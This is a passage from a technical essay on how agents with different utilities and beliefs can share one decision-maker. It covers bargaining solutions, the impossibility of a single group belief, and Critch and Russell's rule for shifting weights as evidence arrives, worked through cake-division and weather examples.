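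The weights that fit this outcome are the reciprocals of the gains, because at the highest product a small move along the frontier raises one agent's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, so Alice's weight is 0.68/1.31, or 0.52, times Bob's. Multiplied by these weights, their gains are equal. Oesterheld requires a compromise to give everyone equal gains but leaves open which units to use, and the Nash solution provides one choice of units.

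Treutlein favours the Nash solution partly because models of haggling also lead to it. If two parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after each rejection, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the chance of a breakdown approaches zero. But the solution favours agents who tolerate risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of dividing a pie between a risk-neutral agent and one whose utility is the square root of its share. If neither gets anything without a deal, the risk-neutral agent gets two thirds.

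The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. It gives the risk-neutral agent 61.8% of the pie. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to one side's bargaining advantage, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives equal shares to agents whose best possible payoffs are the same.

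The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for Alice and Bob depends on which outcomes count when finding the best each could get. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) count only outcomes that neither would refuse, so Alice's best is 12.5 and Bob's is 4.47. The solution then gives Alice 11.30 and Bob 3.85, almost the same as the Nash solution. Treutlein counts every feasible outcome, including those in which one of them gets all 15 units. Alice's best is then 15 and Bob's is 7.63, and the solution gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02. Both versions satisfy participation.

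The two solutions respond differently when options that neither would have chosen are removed. Suppose a new rule forbids any deal that gives Alice more than 11.31. The Nash solution stays the same because the outcome it selected is still available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we count only acceptable outcomes, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to 10.89 for Alice and 4.05 for Bob, because the most Alice could get is now lower. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson's objection to Nash's condition: if all the lost options favoured one agent, why shouldn't the compromise move against that agent?

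Nakada and Nakamura weaken the condition differently, by allowing a solution to return a set of outcomes. This suits an arbitrator who isn't sure how much bargaining power each side has. A weighted version of the Nash solution represents each agent's bargaining power as an exponent on that agent's gain, then multiplies the results. Suppose the arbitrator thinks that Alice's share of the bargaining power is somewhere between one third and two thirds, and rejects an outcome only if another has a higher product for every share in that range. The remaining outcomes run from 10.90 for Alice and 4.05 for Bob to 11.70 for Alice and 3.63 for Bob. Both agents would accept any of these, but they would still need a way to choose one.

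Treutlein objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats agents who share a goal. Suppose three agents are dividing a surplus of 1, and the first two have identical utility functions, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to their shared goal and half to the third agent. The Nash solution maximises $s^2(1-s)$, which counts the shared gain $s$ twice, and gives the shared goal two thirds. The larger share seems fair if there really are two agents, but it also rewards an agent who can pass itself off as two.

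Peitler and Schlag object to both solutions, proving that neither can come from an arbitrator who ranks all lotteries by expected utility. As with Wei Dai's merging AIs, the arbitrator would have to prefer a coin toss to either of its results. They propose discarding every outcome that someone would refuse, scaling each agent's utility from 0 to 1 over the rest, and maximising the sum. This gives Alice 11.36 and Bob 3.82. The method keeps the simplicity of normalisation and ensures that nobody does worse than their outside option. But like the AIs' merger, it cannot pick out a fair compromise when the frontier between two agents is a straight line.

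In one of Oesterheld's examples, no choice of weights can guarantee that everyone benefits. Three people with different tastes pool their strawberry and vanilla cakes, and each person's utility rises in proportion to how much they eat of each flavour. Unless there is a tie, maximising a weighted sum gives all of each flavour to a single person, so at least one of the three gets nothing. Some ways of sharing the cakes would benefit all three, but they have to choose one of these directly instead of relying on weights.

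### What happens without a deal

These bargaining solutions all depend on the outside options, so an agent can increase its share by improving what it would get alone. If Alice could secure 11 without Bob instead of 10, the Nash solution would give her 11.77 instead of 11.31.

An agent may also be able to make the other side's outside option worse. In a game that Treutlein analyses, two agents, whom we can call Carol and Dan, get 3 each if both look after themselves. The Nash solution then gives them 4 each. But Dan has another action that would leave Carol with −3 and himself with 2. If he can commit to taking it unless they reach a deal, the Nash solution gives Dan 4.75 and Carol 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would get if both looked after themselves.

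In 1953, Nash proposed an outside option of this kind, in which each side chooses the threat that gets it the best final bargain. Whether this is the right outside option depends partly on whether threats are credible, since carrying out this threat would leave Dan worse off by 1. Treutlein also thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, and so not to count threats when measuring gains. Alice and Bob don't face this problem, because without a deal neither gives the other anything they could threaten to withhold.

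The time at which agents compare a deal with their outside options matters too. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a button on a cake machine, which lets them either take one portion or send the other agent 1.2 portions. They don't yet know whether the machine makes strawberry or vanilla, and both consider the two equally likely. One values strawberry at 2 per portion and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Without a deal, each expects 1.5. If they agree in advance to maximise the plain sum, whoever prefers the flavour gets 2.2 portions, worth 4.4 in total, and the other gets nothing, so each agent expects 2.2.

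If the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing from this deal and could have had 1 without it. They could instead wait to see the flavour and then double the weight of whoever likes it less. Each would then send 1.2 portions to the other. One would get a value of 1.2 and the other 2.4, which is more than either would get without a deal. But before they know the flavour, waiting is worth only 1.8 to each of them, so both do better by fixing the weights early. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit before they get the information.

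### When a subgroup does better by leaving

The Nash solution, like the split of 12 units into 8, 2 and 2, can give a subgroup a reason to leave. In Treutlein's example, three agents each get 3 alone. Agents 1 and 2 can help each other and agent 3, who can do little for them. The Nash solution gives agents 1 and 2 a payoff of 4.33 each and agent 3 a payoff of 5.67, but agents 1 and 2 could leave together and get 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same weakness here, since it gives the largest gain to agent 3, who contributes least. An agreement with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 is stable, but agent 3 gains nothing from it.

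Sometimes participation and stability conflict. In Treutlein's second example, agents 1 and 2 get 5 each by pursuing their own goals, and agent 3 benefits from this and gets 15. An agreement could give them 6, 6 and 17. But agents 1 and 2 could instead pursue a shared goal and get 8 each, leaving agent 3 with 5. No feasible outcome gives agents 1 and 2 at least 8 each and agent 3 at least 15, so agents 1 and 2 will leave any agreement that agent 3 prefers to no cooperation.

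The difficulty comes from assuming that agent 3 could count on 15. Treutlein proposes measuring its outside option by what it would get if the others formed their own efficient agreements without it, which here is 5. He proves that at least one outcome is stable against every group if utilities are additively separable and a group that leaves expects the outsiders to choose the efficient agreement that is worst for it. Under this assumption, outsiders can cooperate with each other in ways that hurt the group, but can't harm it purely as a punishment.

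### A mediator who knows only directions

So far, whoever chooses the outcome has needed the agents' utility functions. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) considers a mediator who knows only which way each agent would like to move from the current proposal. People often know that they would prefer a little more of something but can't quantify that preference, or they may want to keep the number private.

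Such a mediator cannot always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two agents must choose a number between 0 and 1. The first has a loss of $x^2$ and wants 0, the second has a loss of $(x-1)^2$ and wants 1, and each has a loss of 1 if they fail to agree. Both solutions choose 0.5. If the first agent's loss is $x^4$ instead, the Nash solution moves to 0.596 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.618. In both cases, the first agent always wants a lower number and the second a higher one, so the mediator cannot tell the cases apart.

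Gupta and colleagues multiply each agent's direction by the distance to that agent's favourite point, because directions with equal force would cancel out wherever the mediator starts. At $x$, the first agent pulls down with force $x$ and the second pulls up with force $1-x$, so the proposal settles at 0.5 for either cost function. They prove that if the costs are smooth and strongly convex, the procedure converges to a Pareto optimal result. The mediator can estimate the directions by asking each agent which of two proposals it prefers. In 100 simulated cases with ten investors sharing a stock portfolio, asking more questions brought the result closer to the one exact directions would give. Even with few questions, the median case ended closer to that result than it had started.

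Gupta and colleagues consider it an advantage that replacing $x^2$ with $x^4$ doesn't change the result, because an agent might exaggerate its costs or a model might distort them. But for agents who maximise expected utility, the two cost functions represent different attitudes to risk, so a mediator who ignores the difference ignores a real preference. The method also has a different problem of scale, because its result depends on how we measure distance between proposals. If the agents negotiated over $y = x^2$ instead of $x$, they would settle at $y = 0.5$, or $x \approx 0.71$.

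The procedure also doesn't use outside options, so it doesn't ensure participation. At 0.5, each agent with a squared cost incurs a cost of 0.25. If the second agent could leave and incur only 0.1, the mediator would still propose 0.5, and that agent would refuse.

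## Why no single group belief can respect every agreement when beliefs differ

Agents can choose a compromise by bargaining over expected utilities, but they still need to give the decision-maker an objective. If they disagree about the facts, they could still try to use an ordinary expected-utility maximiser by following procedure (a), with one group belief and one summed utility. This is convenient because the decision-maker doesn't have to keep track of what each agent expected.

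In the cake example, however, this procedure overrules Alice and Bob's shared preference for the bet on the cake's colour over half each. With equal weights, half each scores 20. The bet scores 15 whatever probability the group gives to red, because one of them always gets 30 and the other nothing. Unequal weights don't make the group choose the bet either, because no weight for Alice is both high enough to give her the whole red cake and low enough to give Bob the whole green one. A group that considers both colours possible therefore never chooses the bet, although the bet is Pareto optimal.

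A weaker requirement is that the group never overrule a preference that all its members share. Several theorems show that, outside some special cases, the group can meet it only by copying one agent's preferences and ignoring the others'.

### A proof with two weather forecasts

Suppose Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and Bob thinks it is 0.4. The robot has a book, worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Bob, and a plant, worth 1 to Bob and nothing to Alice. It also has a random number generator whose odds everyone accepts.

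Alice is indifferent between getting the book if it rains and getting a 70% chance of the book, decided by the generator, because both are worth 0.7 to her. Bob is indifferent too, because he doesn't care about the book. By Pareto indifference, the group must also be indifferent.

We can apply Harsanyi's theorem to gambles that use only the generator, since Alice and Bob agree about those odds. The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of theirs, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. If the group gives rain a probability of $P$, its indifference means that

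$$w_A P = 0.7\,w_A,$$

so either $P = 0.7$ or $w_A = 0$. Now compare giving Bob the plant if it rains with giving him a 40% chance of the plant. The same reasoning leads to

$$w_B P = 0.4\,w_B,$$

so either $P = 0.4$ or $w_B = 0$. Since $P$ can't be both 0.7 and 0.4, at least one weight is zero. If Bob's is zero, the group has Alice's utility function and Alice's forecast. (If both are zero, the group is indifferent between all outcomes and has no use for a decision-maker.)

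A compromise, such as equal weights and a 0.55 probability of rain, can lead the group to choose an option that both members like less. Suppose the robot can offer one of two packages. The weather package gives Alice the book if it rains and Bob the plant if it stays dry. The lottery package gives Alice a 65% chance of the book and Bob a 55% chance of the plant. Alice prefers the weather package because she thinks it gives her a 70% chance of the book, and Bob prefers it because he thinks it gives him a 60% chance of the plant. But the group chooses the lottery package, which it scores at ½ × 0.65 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.6. It scores the weather package at only 0.5, since exactly one of them will get a gift. Changing the group's probability of rain wouldn't help, because the weather package would still score 0.5.

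If we add Alice's and Bob's own expected utilities with equal weights, her utility in the rain counts for 0.7 and his for 0.4. When it is dry, hers counts for 0.3 and his for 0.6. The conflict arises because Alice gets more weight than Bob in the rain and less when it is dry, while a single summed utility function has to use the same ratio in both states.

### What the theorems assume

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that derive a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone, and its values from their values alone. It proves that if such a procedure adopts any belief that all members share and guarantees Pareto optimality, then its way of combining beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that the group always copies the beliefs of one particular member.

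Keeping beliefs separate from values is a substantial assumption, but dropping it does not solve the problem. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) took a fixed set of agents, each with their own probabilities and utilities, and asked whether any probability and utility function for the group would respect their shared preferences. The group could arrive at these functions in any way, including by basing its probability of rain on who wants the book and who wants the plant. Under weak versions of the Pareto principle, if the agents are sufficiently different from each other, the group has to copy one of them, and under the strong version there is no solution.

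Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had obtained a version for two agents in 1989. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin later restated his own theorem in a simpler setting like theirs, which includes lotteries with known odds. The following results hold for two agents whose probabilities differ and whose utility functions are not rescaled or inverted versions of each other.

| Pareto principle | What the group can do |
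|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | copy one agent, or reverse all of one agent's preferences |
| Semistrong Pareto | copy one agent |
| Strong Pareto | nothing satisfies it |

Strong Pareto rules out even a dictator, as the plant example shows. If the group copies Alice, it doesn't care whether Bob gets the plant. But Bob wants it and Alice doesn't mind, so strong Pareto requires the group to prefer giving it to him. Both weights must therefore be positive, which would require the group's probability of rain to be both 0.7 and 0.4.

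Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, describe this as a challenge to Harsanyi's theorem and to the way economists judge institutions such as financial markets, where traders often disagree about the future. They report that Mongin traced the problem to what he called spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice for contradictory reasons. Alice and Bob's shared preference for the bet on the cake is an example. One response, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler adopted, is to weaken the Pareto principle so that the group may overrule such agreements.

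But each comparison in the rain proof affects only Alice or only Bob, and the other is indifferent whatever the weather, so the proof doesn't start from a bet between them. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that two modest-looking rules are enough for the impossibility. The group must follow shared preferences about outcomes that don't depend on uncertain events, and when a gamble affects only one agent, it must follow that agent's preference. Nakamura calls the second rule "Liberalism". Anyone who blames the impossibility on spurious unanimity therefore also has to let the group overrule Alice's forecast even when only she has anything at stake.

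### When nothing matters to one agent alone

The proof assumes that for each agent there are two outcomes where only that agent prefers one to the other. The cake example meets this assumption, even though every slice for Alice is a slice that Bob doesn't get, because the outcomes can be lotteries. Half each is worth 20 to both of them. A lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability 2/3 and Bob the whole cake with probability 1/3 is worth 20 to her and 10 to him. Only Bob cares which of these the robot chooses, and swapping their roles gives a choice that only Alice cares about. Mongin shows that such a pair exists for every agent unless one agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', plus a constant, where the weights can be negative. For two agents, neither of whom is indifferent to everything, the only exceptions are identical tastes and exactly opposed tastes.

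The problem does not arise when the agents have the same utility function. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the chance of rain but want the same things from a picnic. The group can adopt their shared utility function and the average of their probabilities of rain, 0.55. The expected utility of any plan is then halfway between the values that Alice and Bob give it, so if both prefer one plan to another, the group does too. If they share beliefs but have different utility functions, the group can average their utilities in the same way. When both beliefs and utilities differ, averaging both can lead the group to reject a plan that Alice and Bob each prefer.

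With three or more agents there are stranger exceptions. Suppose a friend values every outcome at the average of Alice's and Bob's utilities and gives rain a probability of 0.9. Nothing now matters to Alice alone, because the friend cares about her too. Give Alice a weight of 4, Bob a weight of 1 and the friend a weight of 8, and let $\mathbb{E}_{p}$ be the expectation when rain has probability $p$. The sum of the three agents' own expected utilities is

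$$4\,\mathbb{E}_{0.7}[U_A] + \mathbb{E}_{0.4}[U_B] + 8\,\mathbb{E}_{0.9}\Big[\tfrac{U_A+U_B}{2}\Big] = 8\,\mathbb{E}_{0.8}[U_A] + 5\,\mathbb{E}_{0.8}[U_B].$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a single decision-maker who gives rain a probability of 0.8. It counts all three agents and respects every preference they share. This works only because the friend's forecast is more extreme than Bob's or Alice's. If the friend's probability were 0.5, between Bob's and Alice's, no set of positive weights would produce a single group probability.

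Mongin also considered the case where the value of an outcome can depend on the state, as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather. The group can then satisfy every version of the Pareto principle. For example, it can give Alice's utility a weight of 0.7 in the rain and 0.3 when it is dry, and give Bob's 0.4 and 0.6. But this objective no longer determines what the group believes, because we could lower its probability of rain and raise its utilities in the rain to compensate without changing any of its choices. Mongin therefore thinks this solution gives up on the group having probabilities in any meaningful sense. A decision-maker could also openly drop the single group belief and use each agent's own beliefs.

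To recover definite probabilities, Mongin used a method that also takes into account what each agent would prefer if it held other, specified beliefs. The impossibility then returns for any set of states in which the agents' tastes are different enough. In one of his examples, an adventurous holidaymaker and a quiet one care about different activities in good weather, but neither cares about any of them in bad weather. The group has to copy one person's relative odds for different kinds of good weather, but the result doesn't determine how likely the group should think bad weather is.

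### Agents who give a range of probabilities

So far every agent has had an exact probability for rain. Real agents' beliefs are often less precise, which leaves more room for agreement. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a European climate policy. The French government puts the chance that warming will reach 4°C under the policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. Each government represents its beliefs by a set of probabilities, and prefers one option to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility for every probability in the set. If which option has the higher expected utility depends on the probability used, the government has no preference between them.

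Danan and colleagues prove that, when each agent cares about some outcomes that no other agent cares about, a group respects all the preferences its members share in this sense if and only if it meets two conditions. Its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, and every probability in its set must also belong to the set of every agent with a positive weight. To give both governments a positive weight, the European Commission would have to use probabilities between 40% and 50%.

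The reason is similar to that in the rain proof. Suppose that if warming reaches 4°C, France receives a prize that only France cares about. France likes this bet at least as much as a 10% chance of the prize in a fair lottery, but no more than a 50% chance. Britain is indifferent, so the Commission has to agree with France. If France's weight is positive, the Commission therefore can't give 4°C warming a probability below 10% or above 50%. In the same way, a prize that only Britain cares about keeps the Commission's probability within Britain's limits.

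The Commission could therefore choose 45%, add up the two governments' utilities, and follow procedure (a) without overruling any preference they share. This improves on the case of exact probabilities, but partly because the group has fewer preferences to respect. If Alice replaced her 0.7 with a range from 0.4 to 0.7, she would no longer prefer the book if it rains to a 65% chance of the book, so choosing the lottery package wouldn't overrule her.

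The Commission also ends up with a narrower range than either government, though nobody has learned anything new. This makes sense if France and Britain have different but compatible evidence, which Danan and colleagues mention as one way overlapping ranges could arise. It makes less sense if one range is narrow because of overconfidence. If Britain insisted on exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use exactly 45% or give Britain no weight. If France's range ran only from 10% to 30%, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and one government would have to get no weight.

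### When some probabilities are more plausible than others

A range treats every probability inside it as equally plausible and every probability outside it as not worth considering. Nakamura studies agents who make finer distinctions. Each agent gives every probability distribution $p$ a penalty $c(p)$, which is zero for the distributions it finds most plausible and higher for less plausible ones. It considers an act $f$ at least as good as an act $g$ if

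$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Thus $f$ can do worse than $g$ under an implausible distribution, as long as the shortfall is no larger than the penalty. An agent with a range is a special case in which the penalty is zero inside the range and infinite outside it.

We might expect these agents to compromise more easily, since each gives some credence to the other's view. Nakamura proves that they can't. If the group respects all shared preferences, and some outcomes matter to each agent alone, then its utility function is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i u_i$ plus a constant, and its own penalty $c_0$ must satisfy

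$$c_0(p) \ \ge\ w_i\,c_i(p) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } p.$$

The group's penalty must also be zero for at least one probability distribution. If it were always at least 0.01, the group would consider a guaranteed 0.99 at least as good as a guaranteed 1. Any distribution with zero penalty for the group must also have zero penalty for every agent with a positive weight. So the group can give every agent a positive weight only if there is a distribution that all of them find most plausible.

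For example, suppose Alice's penalty for a probability $p$ of rain is $10(p-0.50)^2$ and Bob's is $10(p-0.51)^2$. Each person's penalty is only 0.001 at the probability the other prefers. But no single probability makes both penalties zero, so one of them must have a weight of zero.

When the difference is this slight, ignoring the theorem does little damage. Suppose Alice and Bob have exact probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, utilities between 0 and 1, and equal weights, and the group uses 0.505. The group's score for any act is then within 0.005 of the average of Alice's and Bob's own expected utilities. The group can overrule a shared preference only if the act they both prefer would gain them less than 0.01 on average. With forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 and a group probability of 0.55, the same calculation allows average losses of up to 0.3. For a group that can tolerate small mistakes, the size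 of its members' disagreement therefore matters more than whether they disagree at all.

Nakamura's agents can also have intransitive preferences. They may consider $f$ at least as good as $g$ and $g$ at least as good as $h$, but not $f$ at least as good as $h$. Nakamura accepts this in order to represent degrees of plausibility. Requiring the group's preferences to be transitive doesn't help, because all of the group's probabilities must then be ones that every agent with a positive weight finds most plausible.

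The same condition appears in research on betting. As Nakamura notes, Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki showed in 2008 that when there is no overall risk to share, agents with closely related preferences can reach a Pareto optimal allocation without betting if and only if they share a most plausible probability distribution. So the disagreements that prevent a group from taking every member into account also give its members a reason to bet with each other.

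### Respecting shared doubts

Agents with vague beliefs often have no preference between two options, and the ordinary Pareto principle then gives the group no guidance. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) argues that a refusal to endorse an option is also information, and proposes a dual of the Pareto principle under which the group must not consider $f$ at least as good as $g$ if no agent does. This adds almost nothing when agents have exact probabilities, because an agent who does not consider $f$ at least as good as $g$ then prefers $g$, but it is a much stronger requirement when agents have ranges of probabilities.

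In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are choosing between the status quo, which is worth 0 to both, and a reform whose results depend on international events. If events go Ann's way, the reform is worth 30 to her and −70 to Bob. If they go Bob's way, it is worth −70 to her and 30 to him. Both think the chance of events going Ann's way is between 20% and 80%. Ann would expect to gain from the reform if that chance were above 70%, and Bob would expect to gain if it were below 30%. Since neither can rule out an expected gain, neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, and under the dual principle the group can't either. But with equal weights, the reform's total value is −40 however events turn out, so the group prefers the status quo whatever it believes.

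Kurata and Nakamura prove that unequal weights don't solve the problem in general. If each agent cares about some outcomes that no other agent cares about, the dual principle requires either that all agents with positive weight have the same exact probabilities, or that one agent, a dictator, has all the weight. Even agents who share the same range of probabilities, and so don't disagree about the facts, need a dictator. The group's set of probabilities must include the dictator's but can be larger. If the group also follows the ordinary Pareto principle, the two sets must be the same.

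Kurata and Nakamura attribute this result to spurious unanimity. Ann's doubts about the status quo depend on probabilities near 80%, while Bob's depend on probabilities near 20%, and no single probability would make the reform good for both. The dual principle is also easier to give up than the ordinary one. Neither politician prefers the reform, so keeping the status quo overrules nobody's preference.

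Vague tastes don't cause the same trouble as vague beliefs. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), the agents agree about all the probabilities but are unsure what they want, so each agent has a set of possible utility functions, as does the group. The dual principle then no longer requires a dictator. As long as all the agents' utility functions rank some two outcomes in the same order, it requires only that whenever we pick one utility function from each agent's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of those we picked, up to a constant. Ann's doubts and Bob's can both count, because one sum can include the utility function behind her doubts and the one behind his. This isn't possible when their doubts depend on different probabilities, because no single expectation can use both sets of probabilities.

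## Keeping each agent's own beliefs and letting the weights move with the evidence

Agents who disagree about the facts can share a decision-maker without agreeing on probabilities. Procedures (b) and (c) both judge each agent's prospects by that agent's own beliefs, but (b) adds up the results once, before the robot has seen anything, while (c) adds them up again after every observation. When Alice and Bob have different beliefs, adding up the results after an observation can prevent a deal they both want.

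### Adding after the colour is known

Under procedure (c), the robot's scores don't depend on the colour of the cake, because by then Alice and Bob agree about it. The robot therefore treats red and green cakes alike unless two options tie. In Proposition 1, Critch and Russell show that every choice of weights leaves Alice or Bob with less than the 27 that both expect from the bet.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
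|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| exactly 1/3 | all to Bob or half each | at most 20 | at least 20 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | half each | 20 | 20 |
| exactly 2/3 | half each or all to Alice | at least 20 | at most 20 |
| above 2/3 | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The ties need a separate check because the robot could use the colour to break them. With a weight of exactly 1/3 on Alice, it could halve a red cake and give Bob the whole of a green one, so that she expects 18 and he expects 29. But the most she can expect at this weight is 20, when the robot always halves the cake. (The published proof mistakenly attributes this maximum to always giving Bob the whole cake, but the error doesn't affect the result.) Procedure (c) can therefore reach some efficient policies, but under all of them either Alice or Bob expects 18 or less.

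### Adding before the colour is known

Under procedure (b), the best policy depends on Alice's weight as follows.

| Alice's weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.053 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.053 to 0.182 | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.182 to 0.818 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.818 to 0.947 | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
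| above 0.947 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

These are the five efficient acts from the original cake example, and the bet wins for a wide range of weights.

The robot bets only if Alice and Bob disagree enough. Suppose Alice gives red probability $p$, Bob gives it $1-p$, and their weights are equal. The bet is then worth $30p$ to each of them and an equal split is worth 20, so the robot bets only if $p$ is above 2/3. At $p = 0.6$ the bet is worth 18 to each, so the robot halves every cake even though they disagree about the colour. The threshold is this high because they dislike risk. If half a cake were worth only 15 to them, any disagreement would make the bet worthwhile.

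In a 2020 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Critch explained why gains like these matter for cooperation. An inefficient plan may give someone less than their outside option, causing a negotiation to fail when a better plan could have succeeded. For example, suppose a mediator knows only that Alice's and Bob's outside options are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30. The chance that both would accept an equal split is (20/30)², or 44%, compared with (27/30)², or 81%, for the bet. Critch also said that the result was not a recommendation, because betting on people's mistaken beliefs can turn out badly for them.

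The weights alone don't always pick out an acceptable policy. If Alice's outside option were worth 20 and Bob's 28, no row of the table would satisfy both. But when Alice's weight is exactly 2/11 (about 0.182), the second and third rows tie, and the robot could toss a coin to decide between halving a red cake and giving Alice all of it. Alice would then expect 22.5 and Bob 28. As with Wei Dai's merging AIs, every mixture of the tied options has the same weighted sum, so maximising the sum doesn't single out this one. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and each point on it has its own weights.

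### From whole policies to single decisions

Comparing complete policies soon becomes impractical. If the robot divides ten cakes in turn, and each division can depend on all the colours it has seen so far, it has 2,046 situations to plan for and $3^{2046}$ policies to compare. Critch and Russell's Theorem 3 describes what an efficient policy does in each situation, so the robot can work out its decisions one at a time. The proof has three steps.

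The first is the supporting-line argument. The pairs of expected utilities that the robot can deliver form a convex set, so every efficient policy $\pi$ maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A;\pi] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B;\pi]$$

for some weight $w$ on Alice. This is procedure (b).

The second step turns the sum into a decision problem for a single agent. Suppose a coin lands on Alice's side with probability $w$, and the robot can't see the result. If it landed on Alice's side, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's utility function is hers. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and the robot's utility function is his. The robot's expected utility equals the sum above, so its best policy without knowing how the coin landed is also the best joint policy for Alice and Bob.

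*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a tidier version of this step. The earlier definitions multiplied the probability of each observation by the coin's probability a second time, apparently by mistake. The paper also uses the weaker definition of Pareto optimality, which removes the earlier problem with zero weights.

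The third step works backwards. A policy is best for a single expected-utility maximiser if each decision is best given what it has seen and what it will do later. We can therefore solve the last decisions first and then the ones before them. By the time the robot makes a decision, its observations have told it something about the hidden coin. Let $h$ be everything that it has seen and done, and let $L_A(h)$ and $L_B(h)$ be Alice's and Bob's likelihoods for the observations. Bayes' rule gives

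$$P(\text{coin on Alice's side} \mid h) = \frac{w\,L_A(h)}{w\,L_A(h) + (1-w)\,L_B(h)}.$$

The robot weights Alice's expected utility by this probability and Bob's by the remainder. The denominator is the same for every action, so it can be dropped, which leaves the rule in Theorem 3:

$$\max_a\ \ w\,L_A(h)\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A \mid h,a] \;+\; (1-w)\,L_B(h)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B \mid h,a].$$

To score an option, the robot computes each agent's expected utility using that agent's own beliefs, multiplies it by the agent's starting weight and by the probability the agent gave to what the robot has observed, and adds the results. If the cake is red and the starting weights are equal, giving Alice everything scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, halving the cake scores 10, and giving Bob everything scores 1.5. If the cake is green, the scores for giving everything to Alice and to Bob swap. The robot therefore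 carries out the bet, giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

Procedure (b) uses fixed weights to evaluate complete policies. The weights shift only when we break a policy down into single decisions, because each agent valued the policy according to how likely it thought each situation was. Alice thought a red cake was 90% likely, so most of the value she expected from the policy depended on what would happen to a red cake. Bob expected little of his value to come from that case, so he gave up little by letting her have the red cake.

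The bet can also have uneven odds. In an example from Critch, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they appear, Alice's weight relative to Bob's rises by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2). If they don't, Bob's weight relative to Alice's rises by a factor of 8 (0.8/0.1). Critch finds it a little counterintuitive that the robot gives extra weight to the better predictor's utility function as well as to their predictions.

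The rule can make the robot look for information that neither agent would want on their own. Suppose the cake is in a box, and opening the box to check the colour lowers Alice's and Bob's utility by 2 each. If the robot opens the box, it can settle the bet, which is worth 27 − 2 = 25 to each of them. If it leaves the box closed, the best it can do with equal weights is halve the cake, which is worth 20 to each, so it opens the box. If Alice owned the cake alone, she would eat it without caring about the colour. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't matter to any other decision the two people will make, but whoever is holding the money needs to know it to pay the winner.

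If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their likelihoods cancel and the rule reduces to a fixed-weight sum. The weights also stay fixed if Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of everything the robot might observe, even if they disagree about other things. Suppose both think that red and green cakes are equally likely, but Alice thinks red cakes contain nuts and Bob doesn't. If the robot can't detect nuts, seeing the colour won't change the weights. The robot still has to use Alice's beliefs to work out what a red cake is worth to her, so it can't replace both sets of beliefs with one.

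### One decision-maker without one group belief

The robot in the hidden-coin problem can maximise expected utility without contradicting the impossibility theorems, because those theorems require the group to add up utilities in the same way in every state, and the robot's weights depend on the state. With equal starting weights, its probability of red is 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Its utility function is $0.9\,U_A + 0.1\,U_B$ if the cake is red and $0.1\,U_A + 0.9\,U_B$ if the cake is green.

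Mongin had already shown that a group can satisfy every version of the Pareto principle if utility depends on the state, but that this leaves the group's beliefs undefined. The robot's beliefs are undefined in the same way. We could say instead that it thinks red is 90% likely, with weights of 0.5 on Alice and 0.056 on Bob if the cake is red, and 0.5 on Alice and 4.5 on Bob if it is green, and it would make all the same choices.

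A robot that followed procedure (a) could also use the average probability of 0.5, but it would split the cake in half. It would average the beliefs and add the utilities separately, losing the link between each agent's forecast and interests that the hidden coin preserves.

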